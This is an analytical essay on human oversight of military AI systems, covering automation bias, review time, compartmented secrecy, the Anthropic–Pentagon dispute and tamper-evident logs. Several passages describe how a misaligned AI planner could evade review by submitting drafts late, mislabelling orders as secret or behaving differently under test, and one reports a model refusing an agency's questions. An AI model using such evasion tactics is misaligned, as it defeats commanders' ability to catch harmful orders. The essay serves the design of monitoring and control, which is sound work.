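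Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave an identification task in a national security setting to 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty also affected the answers, as did whether the researchers described the human or AI adviser as highly competent. If officers follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could leave them more prone to automation bias than no course. But the participants were members of the public, and the study compared people with different levels of knowledge rather than measuring the effect of training.

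Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that a newer study of cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, suggests training could reduce automation bias among military personnel, though he cautioned that cadets' training is probably not representative of the force. According to a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), another study found that soldiers grew more sceptical of algorithms when the stakes were high, and that explanations changed this. That account is second-hand, and another reader wondered whether the soldiers would have acted differently had they not been studied. An explanation can also persuade a sceptical soldier without being true.

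Even a sceptical officer may miss harmful orders because they are so rare. Psychologists who study visual search have repeatedly found that people miss a target more often when it seldom appears. They give up looking sooner and become less willing to report that they have found something. The colonel's officers are in a similar position, though they read orders rather than search images. They see eight alarms a day, but a real one only about every 26 days.

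If officers recognised only 60% of the harmful orders the monitor flagged, a harmful order would get through somewhere in the general's five sectors about every 12 days, instead of every 100. The general could counter this by planting fake harmful orders among the alarms, much as airport security software inserts images of weapons into baggage scans. One planted order a day in each sector would make the colonel's officers far more used to finding something. The planted orders would also lengthen the queue, and the program would have to make sure none reached a crew.

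Making the system more reliable can make the officers reviewing its output less attentive. In *From Reliability to Fit*, Pfaff (2026) warns that attention may wane when people only monitor displays. He cites an argument by Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because a system that often fails keeps people alert. Pfaff acknowledges in a note that the research on attention is mixed. The colonel shouldn't choose a worse system to keep her staff alert, since its ordinary mistakes would do harm every night. But she also shouldn't assume that her staff will catch a bad order as reliably when one in a thousand is bad as they did when one in ten was.

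### A minute to decide

The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 show how these problems combine. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no friendly reply to its electronic identification signal. The British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet after the system mistook his aircraft for a ballistic missile.

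Kahn and colleagues include Army and Navy air-defence incidents among their case studies of automation bias, but over-reliance was probably only part of the cause. The battery that shot down the Tornado also lacked its full communications equipment, which could have given it a better picture of the aircraft nearby. Even with five minutes to decide, the crew might have made the same decision if they had no one to ask. And if the track had been a missile homing in on their radar, waiting could have killed them. The colonel therefore needs to give her crews permission to doubt the screen and a second source of information they can consult within the minute, such as a direct line to a neighbouring radar.

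### Whether speed is worth the risk

In a strategy memorandum dated 9 January 2026, the US Department of War (2026) tells its senior officials to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". It wants to be able to deploy new AI models within 30 days of their public release. A "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly may waive requirements that are not in statute, and the memorandum lists testing and certification among the areas where officials must remove obstacles.

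The memorandum does not define "alignment", and the passage is mainly about how fast the department adopts AI, not how fast an officer approves a strike. But fast adoption also affects review. The colonel's estimates of her monitor's detection rate and of how much honest orders vary apply to the model she tested. If a new model arrives before she repeats those tests, her officers will be reviewing a system whose behavior they don't know.

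A later strategy for using AI on warships and in Marine units repeats the ranking, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of by reliability or performance. That is slightly overstated, because the January memorandum also orders measures of "mission impact". But the memorandum requires monthly reports on deployment speed and sets no comparable measure of how well anyone reviews the results.

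The case for speed is strongest where the enemy sets the pace. If enemy software redirects a drone swarm every ten seconds, a force that needs five minutes to respond will lose, however careful it is. But the memorandum applies one ranking to everything from battle management to office work, and the right balance between speed and review depends on the decision. If a missile engagement is delayed by five minutes, the town could lose a power station. The same delay to next week's target list would do almost no harm, while an error in that list could kill a hundred children.

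In September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of House members, that AI had cut decision times in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She argued that the human who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said, according to Military Times. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that this speed makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgement. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* raises a similar concern that officers who review every target may depend too much on the system.

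None of this testimony, as Military Times reports it, included a measurement of how often hurried reviewers fail. Mysyshyn proposed getting one by testing systems under realistic time pressure and checking whether operators can interrupt them. The colonel could do this by sending her staff planted harmful orders at the rate of a real raid and recording how detection falls as the queue grows. She could then limit how many orders each reviewer handles per hour.

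The commission opened the hearing with a story from Iraq that suggests review depends on more than time. In 2004 Nick Ellison, an American squad leader in Kirkuk, came upon two young men firing a machine gun from a car. He had only moments to decide, but he saw panic in one man's face and told his soldiers to hold fire. The men were celebrating their brother's wedding. An officer who has ten minutes but only the system's own report may be less able to correct a mistake than Ellison, who could see the man for himself.

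### Approving plans in advance

Defenders of AI command can reply that most military decisions are not made in seconds. Commanders spend days on a campaign plan and hours planning a night's supply. They can approve plans and limits beforehand and leave only the execution to machines. Caine described the first strikes on Iran as the culmination of months, and in some cases years, of planning against those targets. If so, the first day's rate of 42 targets an hour is weak evidence of how much time officers had to examine them.

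*Synthesized Command & Control*, an opinion article by Elise Annett and James Giordano in Breaking Defense, takes this reply furthest. They argue that approval at the moment of a strike comes too late, since algorithms have already positioned forces and chosen priorities, and that approving every step would give up the speed that makes AI attractive. They would build the commander's intent into the software as constraints and priorities that shape everything it does. Their proposal has no test results yet. If the constraints are inside an untrusted system, the colonel would still have to trust that system to follow them, which limits in a separate fire-control computer would not require.

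RUSI, a British defence research institute, considers the timing of human judgement the central question of command. Its article contrasts Midnight Hammer, the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, with the 2026 campaign, which it treats as a case of improvised authority. A short raid on a few sites is much easier to approve in advance than weeks of strikes against an enemy that moves. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment made the related point at the hearing that if commanders decide beforehand how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine works within their rule. This rightly makes commanders responsible, but their rule may not work as intended if the machine applies it to inaccurate facts.

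Having more time before a campaign also doesn't guarantee a good review. The school in Minab was on the target list for the first day, which had more preparation than any other part of the campaign. Nobody had updated the record during the slow years before the war, so tempo on the day can't fully explain the failure.

An approval also goes out of date. Suppose officers examine 1,000 targets thoroughly, and each month 1% of the sites change in a way that matters. After a year, about 114 of the approvals are wrong. Shortly before a strike, the officers can correct most of these by comparing a new satellite image with the one they used for the original review. This takes far less time than repeating the review, so it is a good use of the few minutes that tempo allows.

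If urgent orders get less review, a misaligned system could reduce the review an order gets by submitting it late. An AI planner that determined at noon that a battery needed moving could withhold the draft until three minutes before a raid, when the colonel can only sign or refuse. She can remove the advantage of submitting late by deciding in advance that late drafts don't go out and that the approved plan stands unless a source outside the system confirms the emergency. Under this rule, she will sometimes refuse a late draft that was better than the approved plan.

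### Review time in each role

The time available for review depends on the decision as well as on the system's role. These are plausible times for the colonel's sector:

| Role | Typical decision | Time for review | What a human can do in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser | Where to keep interceptors tonight | Hours | Check the facts and write an independent option |
| Planner | A convoy order or radar schedule | 30 minutes to several hours, but only minutes during a raid | Read every draft on a quiet night, and only the most dangerous ones in a raid |
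| Delegate | Changing a convoy's time, or firing at a drone | Up to an hour for the convoy, but seconds for the drone | Countermand the convoy order, but rarely the firing order |
| Commander of machines | Reassigning uncrewed launchers after each new radar track | Seconds, continuously | Set limits beforehand, watch for trouble and cut the links |

When a decision is urgent, an AI system that only advises can leave less time for review than one that issues orders itself. Advice on whether to fire at a missile one minute away gives the colonel less time to think than a system's order to move a convoy at midnight. So she should decide how much authority to give the system separately for each kind of decision, based on the worst conditions she expects, not average ones.

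The roles can also change without anyone deciding they should. If a raid brings 40 drafts in an hour and the colonel signs each one, she has at most 90 seconds per draft. Once she is signing without reading, her planner has in practice become a delegate. It may then have more freedom than a real delegate, because she wrote limits for a delegate but relied on her signature to control a planner.

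## How secrecy limits review

More time doesn't help an officer review an order if they aren't allowed to know the reasons for it. Armed forces hide their operations from the public and from the company that built the AI system. They also compartmentalize plans so that most of their own people can't see them, and they may want to keep the AI system from knowing how they check it. There are good reasons for this secrecy, but each kind excludes someone who might have noticed a harmful order.

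### A feint the monitor may not know about

Suppose tonight's deception plan, which sends empty lorries down the eastern road as a feint, is in a compartment open only to the colonel, her operations officer and the AI system that drafted it. The monitor, which has no access to the plan, can tell from the loading crews' counts that the lorries carry nothing useful, and from patrol reports that drones have been looking for targets on that road, so it flags the order, as it should.

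The alarm goes to a duty officer who isn't cleared to know about the plan either. If he holds the order, the feint fails and the drones may find the real convoy. If the colonel explains the plan to him, one more person knows it, and a plan that raises alarms on several shifts soon stops being secret. The colonel could tell him to pass any order marked as part of a secret plan, but then the system could get any order past him by marking it that way.

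An operations officer can store the approved details (the number of lorries, the road and the hour) in a small program inside the compartment. The monitor submits the order, and the program returns only "match" or "no match". The duty officer learns that a plan exists but not what it is, and the AI system can't pass the check just by claiming that the order matches. The check catches orders that depart from the plan, but not flaws in the plan itself, which only two people are in a position to notice.

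Without such a program, compartments also make the monitor's alarms less informative. Suppose 20 of the sector's 400 daily orders depend on facts the monitor can't see, and it flags 60% of those orders even when they are sound. The colonel then gets about 20 alarms a day instead of eight, and only about one alarm in 520 is real, instead of one in 210.

### A monitor admitted to everything

The general could avoid these alarms by admitting one monitor to every compartment. But then an enemy who broke into the monitor, or bribed one of its administrators, would get every plan at once. A trusted monitor can also leak secrets unintentionally when it explains an alarm. If it writes that the lorries are decoys, whoever reads the alarm learns about the feint. The general could have it report only a score, but his officers would then have much less information when deciding whether to release a held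 order.

Suppose there are 12 compartments, and each monitor has a 1% chance of being breached in a year. With a separate monitor in each compartment, the chance of at least one breach is about 11%, but a breach normally exposes only one compartment. With a single monitor for all 12, the chance is 1%, but a breach exposes all of them. Either way, an average of 0.12 compartments are exposed a year. The single monitor is still probably the worse choice, because an enemy will try harder to break into it and because plans often reveal more when read together.

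A monitor that sees only one compartment's orders misses conflicts with other compartments. If one compartment sends decoy lorries down the eastern road and another has hidden a reconnaissance team beside it, both monitors will approve the orders and the decoys will draw enemy drones to the team. Someone therefore has to see both plans. This can be a human officer who reads only the few orders that involve the same road, hour or radio frequency as another compartment's orders.

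Auditors have the same difficulty with access, but secrets often become less sensitive with time. By morning the enemy knows that the eastern convoy was empty, so the colonel loses little by showing the auditors the plan. But a secret source, such as a tapped enemy telephone, may need protection for years. Auditors who examined 5% of orders had a 95% chance of catching at least one of a hundred harmful ones. That chance falls to 60% if 70 of the hundred are in compartments closed to the auditors, and to zero if all of them are, however many other orders the auditors examine.

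### What a developer sees on a classified network

The company that trained a model usually knows the most about its faults, and it learns about new ones from customers. On a classified network, those reports can stop. If the same model made the same strange error in three commands, each command might see a single odd case, and the developer might not hear about any of them.

The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), it is undisputed that Anthropic only supplies Claude Gov, its model for national security users, to the Pentagon or a main contractor. OpenAI reached a different arrangement on 27 February 2026 and published parts of it in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). The right-hand column below gives OpenAI's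 own description, which no court has tested.

| Matter | Anthropic's Claude Gov | OpenAI's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | On systems of the department, its contractors and cloud providers | In the cloud only, never on devices in the field |
| Automatic monitoring | A safeguard records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores | OpenAI runs and updates classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses |
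| Sight of how the military uses it | Anthropic can't view prompts | Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers are "in the loop" |
| Control after delivery | Anthropic can't alter the model or shut it down, only train a replacement | OpenAI keeps full discretion over its safety software |
| Limits on use | Contract terms that Anthropic has no technical means to enforce | Contract terms, plus the classifiers and the restriction to the cloud |

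OpenAI says its arrangement lets it verify independently that nobody crosses its red lines against mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. That would be an improvement over a contract whose terms the developer can't check are being followed. But the published terms don't specify what OpenAI's cleared staff may read or whether they can access compartmented information. An engineer with a Top Secret clearance still can't read a colonel's deception plan without being admitted to the compartment that holds it.

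The classifiers also don't address the colonel's problem, because they are meant to stop the government from misusing the model. A misaligned system that sends a convoy down a dangerous road is doing ordinary logistics, which crosses none of OpenAI's red lines. A classifier would need her stock counts and road reports to detect the harm, and enforcing the red lines doesn't require giving it that data.

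Even the red lines leave room for interpretation. The contract allows use for "all lawful purposes" and bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI argues that a later change of policy wouldn't loosen this restriction, because the contract refers to the rules as they stood when it was signed. On 2 March the parties added an explicit ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, and the department affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use the service. OpenAI could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but it would have to learn of the breach first.

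Giving the developer more control also creates risks. If OpenAI's monitoring software wrongly blocked a request during a raid, the colonel couldn't change its threshold. If the system ran only in the cloud, she would also lose it whenever the enemy cut her connection, and would need her fallback immediately.

### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about how much say a developer should keep over how its AI is used. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He accepted that the department makes military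 decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier.

The department saw this as a supplier claiming a veto over operations. In a memo of 2 March, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also claimed that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. It would be a serious defect if the colonel had to call a company in San Francisco during a raid. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

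Defense Secretary Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, under two statutes. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. By then the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could reach deployed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

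The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld the designation under the other statute on 25 September, by two votes to one. That statute covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a system, and the majority held that it requires no hostile intent. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains the majority's reasoning that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even if the company can't alter the model afterwards. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges found it reasonable to fear deaths if Claude refused to cooperate in combat, partly because it had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. This appears to be the episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention described in the California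 ruling. The agency was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The California injunction still blocks the broader ban, but the Pentagon can direct its contractors to remove Claude from work they do for it.

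The appeals court was right to worry about training, which can leave a model with aims that nobody intended. But this risk applies to every developer's model, so replacing Claude with a competitor doesn't remove it. The California court faulted the department for not explaining why its own tests before deployment would fail to find hidden biases. One good explanation is that a model may behave differently under test, but that applies to every supplier's models too. On the majority's reasoning, OpenAI might even look riskier than Anthropic, because it keeps more control over what it has delivered.

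The ruling may also discourage developers from building in checks. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that seventeen former national security officials made this argument in a court filing on 20 October. They warned that no company can keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department dislikes can lead to a designation. Several served in Democratic administrations and have political reasons to object, though the group also includes officials from Republican ones.

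### Who may inspect a secret programme

If neither the public nor the developer can see how a command uses its AI system, officials with clearances have to review that use. The Pentagon's inspector general can audit classified work, but the Inspector General Act lets the defence secretary stop an audit that needs sensitive operational plans or intelligence if the secretary judges this necessary for national security. The inspector general must then tell Congress within 30 days, but the audit stays blocked. Officials can also obstruct an audit less formally, as they did when they refused inspectors access to the tool for tracking civilian-harm reforms.

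Congress has a legal right to information about special access programmes, which hold the most closely guarded military secrets and have extra rules about who may see them. Under section 119 of Title 10 of the US Code, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees 30 days before it starts such a programme and must report on these programmes every year. The defence secretary can withhold information from the full committees on national security grounds, but must then give it to each committee's chair and senior minority member, so someone from each party is informed. But a senator who may not discuss a briefing with technical staff will struggle to judge whether a monitor's false alarm rate is acceptable.

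These rules also cover programmes rather than individual orders. Congress might learn that the Pentagon has bought an AI planner for air defence, but it would rarely hear about an order for a single feint. Committees usually learn about particular orders after something has gone wrong, and they then need records from the military and its contractors.

Those records became harder to get on 20 November 2026, when President Trump ordered all federal contractors and subcontractors to consult the White House before answering Congress (Los Angeles Times, *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House before responding*, 2026). They must withhold communications that the administration considers privileged, and can lose their contracts if they don't. *Trump tightens grip on information shared with Congress* (Higham, 2026) reports that agencies are to consider suitable penalties, which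 are not automatic. The White House says the order protects against congressional overreach, and presidents of both parties have used executive privilege to resist inquiries. The order comes weeks before Democrats take control of both chambers.

Executive privilege has limits, and a committee can challenge a refusal in court, but this is slow. If a committee wanted to know whether an AI system had caused the loss of an airfield, the companies that supplied the model, the cloud services and the targeting software would each have to ask the White House before answering. By the time a court had decided, the military might have replaced the model several times.

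### What the defence authorisation acts require

Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that Congress has made most of its AI law through the annual defence bill. Three sections of the 2026 act, which became law in December 2025, bear on secret uses of AI.

Section 1533 requires the defence secretary to set up a team to assess and oversee AI models. WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) gives the deadline as June 2026, but it is unconfirmed whether the Pentagon met it. The team must also write a department-wide framework with standards for performance, testing, security and ethical use. AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions* gives June 2027 as the deadline for the framework, though a wiki is a weak source for a legal date. The framework could matter a great deal to the colonel if it required each command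 to measure its monitor's detection rate on classified orders. If it covered only performance, she would learn how good the system's plans are but nothing about its aims.

Section 1535 creates a steering committee to forecast how advanced AI models will develop and consider how to govern them. Its report is due on 31 January 2027. Under the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")*, the report must be unclassified and public, and only an annex may be secret. This is unusually open for the subject. The report will be less useful if all the findings about military systems are in the annex. The committee's mandate expires at the end of 2027.

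*AFPI Priorities in the FY26 NDAA*, from the America First Policy Institute, describes a provision that applies intelligence agencies' AI policies to publicly available models hosted in classified environments. This appears to be Section 6603. Without it, an agency might treat such a model as exempt from its rules once the model was inside the network. The provision wouldn't bind the colonel's headquarters, but it could cover the agency that supplies her intelligence. There is no public account of how far the agencies have carried it out.

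A House Armed Services Committee print for the 2027 act proposes a central repository of test facilities, regional test hubs and a larger demonstration of near real-time monitoring on weapon platforms. The monitoring is part of a section on hardening weapons against cyberattack, so it might reveal that somebody had tampered with a launcher, but not that an AI system had sent the launcher a harmful order. The final act may differ. The House provision that would give Congress the report on the Minab school strike is more directly relevant to secrecy, but it covers only one inquiry.

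### Hiding the checks from the system

The colonel has reason to keep the system from finding out which orders the auditors will pick and which orders in the monitor's queue are planted. These secrets are hard to keep for long, because current models read whatever their operators connect them to and later models may learn from today's documents.

Secrecy conflicts with outside review. If a general publishes the weaknesses of his AI monitor so that Congress can judge it, a future AI system may learn them too. If he hides them, his own officers may trust the monitor more than they should. Cryptographers settled a similar question long ago by assuming that the enemy knows a cipher's design and keeping only the key secret. The general can similarly let outsiders examine the monitor's method, sampling rate and test results, and hide only the random choices made each day.

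A check that works only while the system doesn't know about it deserves little confidence, because nobody can be sure what the system has worked out. The general should estimate his detection rate by assuming the system knows how the check works.

### Cleared evaluators and monitors inside the network

One remedy is to bring in outside evaluators, who could plant harmful orders on the classified network, measure what the monitor catches, and report the results to someone other than the general. But vetting Anthropic for a company-level Top Secret clearance took 18 months, and the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days of their release. Evaluators therefore need clearances well before anyone knows which model they will test, and they also need access to at least some compartments.

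Evaluators need protection from Pentagon pressure. A firm that depends on the Pentagon for contracts and access has reason to soften bad news, and the fight over Anthropic won't have reassured such firms. Congress or the inspector general could appoint evaluators for fixed terms and pay them from a separate budget. OpenAI's cleared researchers know its models better than any outsider and can help the evaluators, but they can't replace them because OpenAI sells the models.

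A monitor inside the classified network avoids the need to send secrets out. It can read the real stock counts and road reports, and it keeps working if a developer loses its contract. Claude Gov's risk scores are a simple version that already exists. But the scores can't stop anything, so they protect people only if someone reads them, and the company best placed to interpret them isn't allowed to. The military could give the developer monthly totals, or examples with the places and units changed. Cleared staff would have to check that the changes hid the secret without removing the fault the example was meant to show.

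The monitor will also become outdated if nobody outside can update it. Any update could be used to tamper with it, so the command should test each new version on old orders before relying on it. The command could run these tests in the isolated environments for AI experiments that section 1534 of the 2026 act calls for.

### Sealed records

Sometimes nobody outside the compartment can see an order for months. The military can still make the record hard to alter in the meantime by using a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, or fingerprint. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from the fingerprint.

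The logging software computes a fingerprint for each order by hashing its record together with the previous fingerprint, so the fingerprint after 400 orders depends on all 400 records. The colonel's headquarters sends that last fingerprint to the inspector general, who learns nothing about the orders from it. If someone later rewrites order 212, every fingerprint from that order on changes, and the last one no longer matches the inspector general's copy. The software should also add a long random number to each record, since an outsider could otherwise guess a short order and test the guess against the fingerprint.

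The interval between fingerprints determines how much of the record someone could rewrite. If headquarters sends one a day and a night goes badly, someone could rewrite the whole night's record before morning. If it sends one every ten minutes, they could change only the latest ten minutes.

A matching fingerprint proves that nobody has altered the record since it was sealed, but not that the record was true. If the AI system supplied a false stock count, the seal preserves it. The log may also omit orders, so the battery crews' equipment can seal its own list of the orders it received for auditors to compare with the log. A fingerprint also can't restore a deleted record, so a second encrypted copy has to be kept outside the headquarters.

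Deciding who can open that copy is more a political question than a technical one. The key could be split between the headquarters, the inspector general and a congressional committee, so that opening the records requires any two of them. The headquarters couldn't block an inquiry alone, and no single outsider could leak the plans. The executive branch would probably object to Congress holding part of a key to operational secrets, and a retired judge with a clearance might be easier to agree on. A fixed opening date would also help, because officials couldn't delay the opening until after an election, as Hegseth's advisers intended to do with the Minab report.

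In a case unrelated to AI, government lawyers promised to preserve the records of Project Meridian, a Pentagon advisory panel. Judge Amy Berman Jackson ordered the Pentagon to keep them anyway, treating the promise as a request for trust without verification, according to Defense Daily's *Project Meridian Activities ‘Have Been Entirely Opaque,’ Judge Says*. Sealed records would let a judge check whether the Pentagon had kept such a promise, but only a legal penalty would give officials a reason to keep it.
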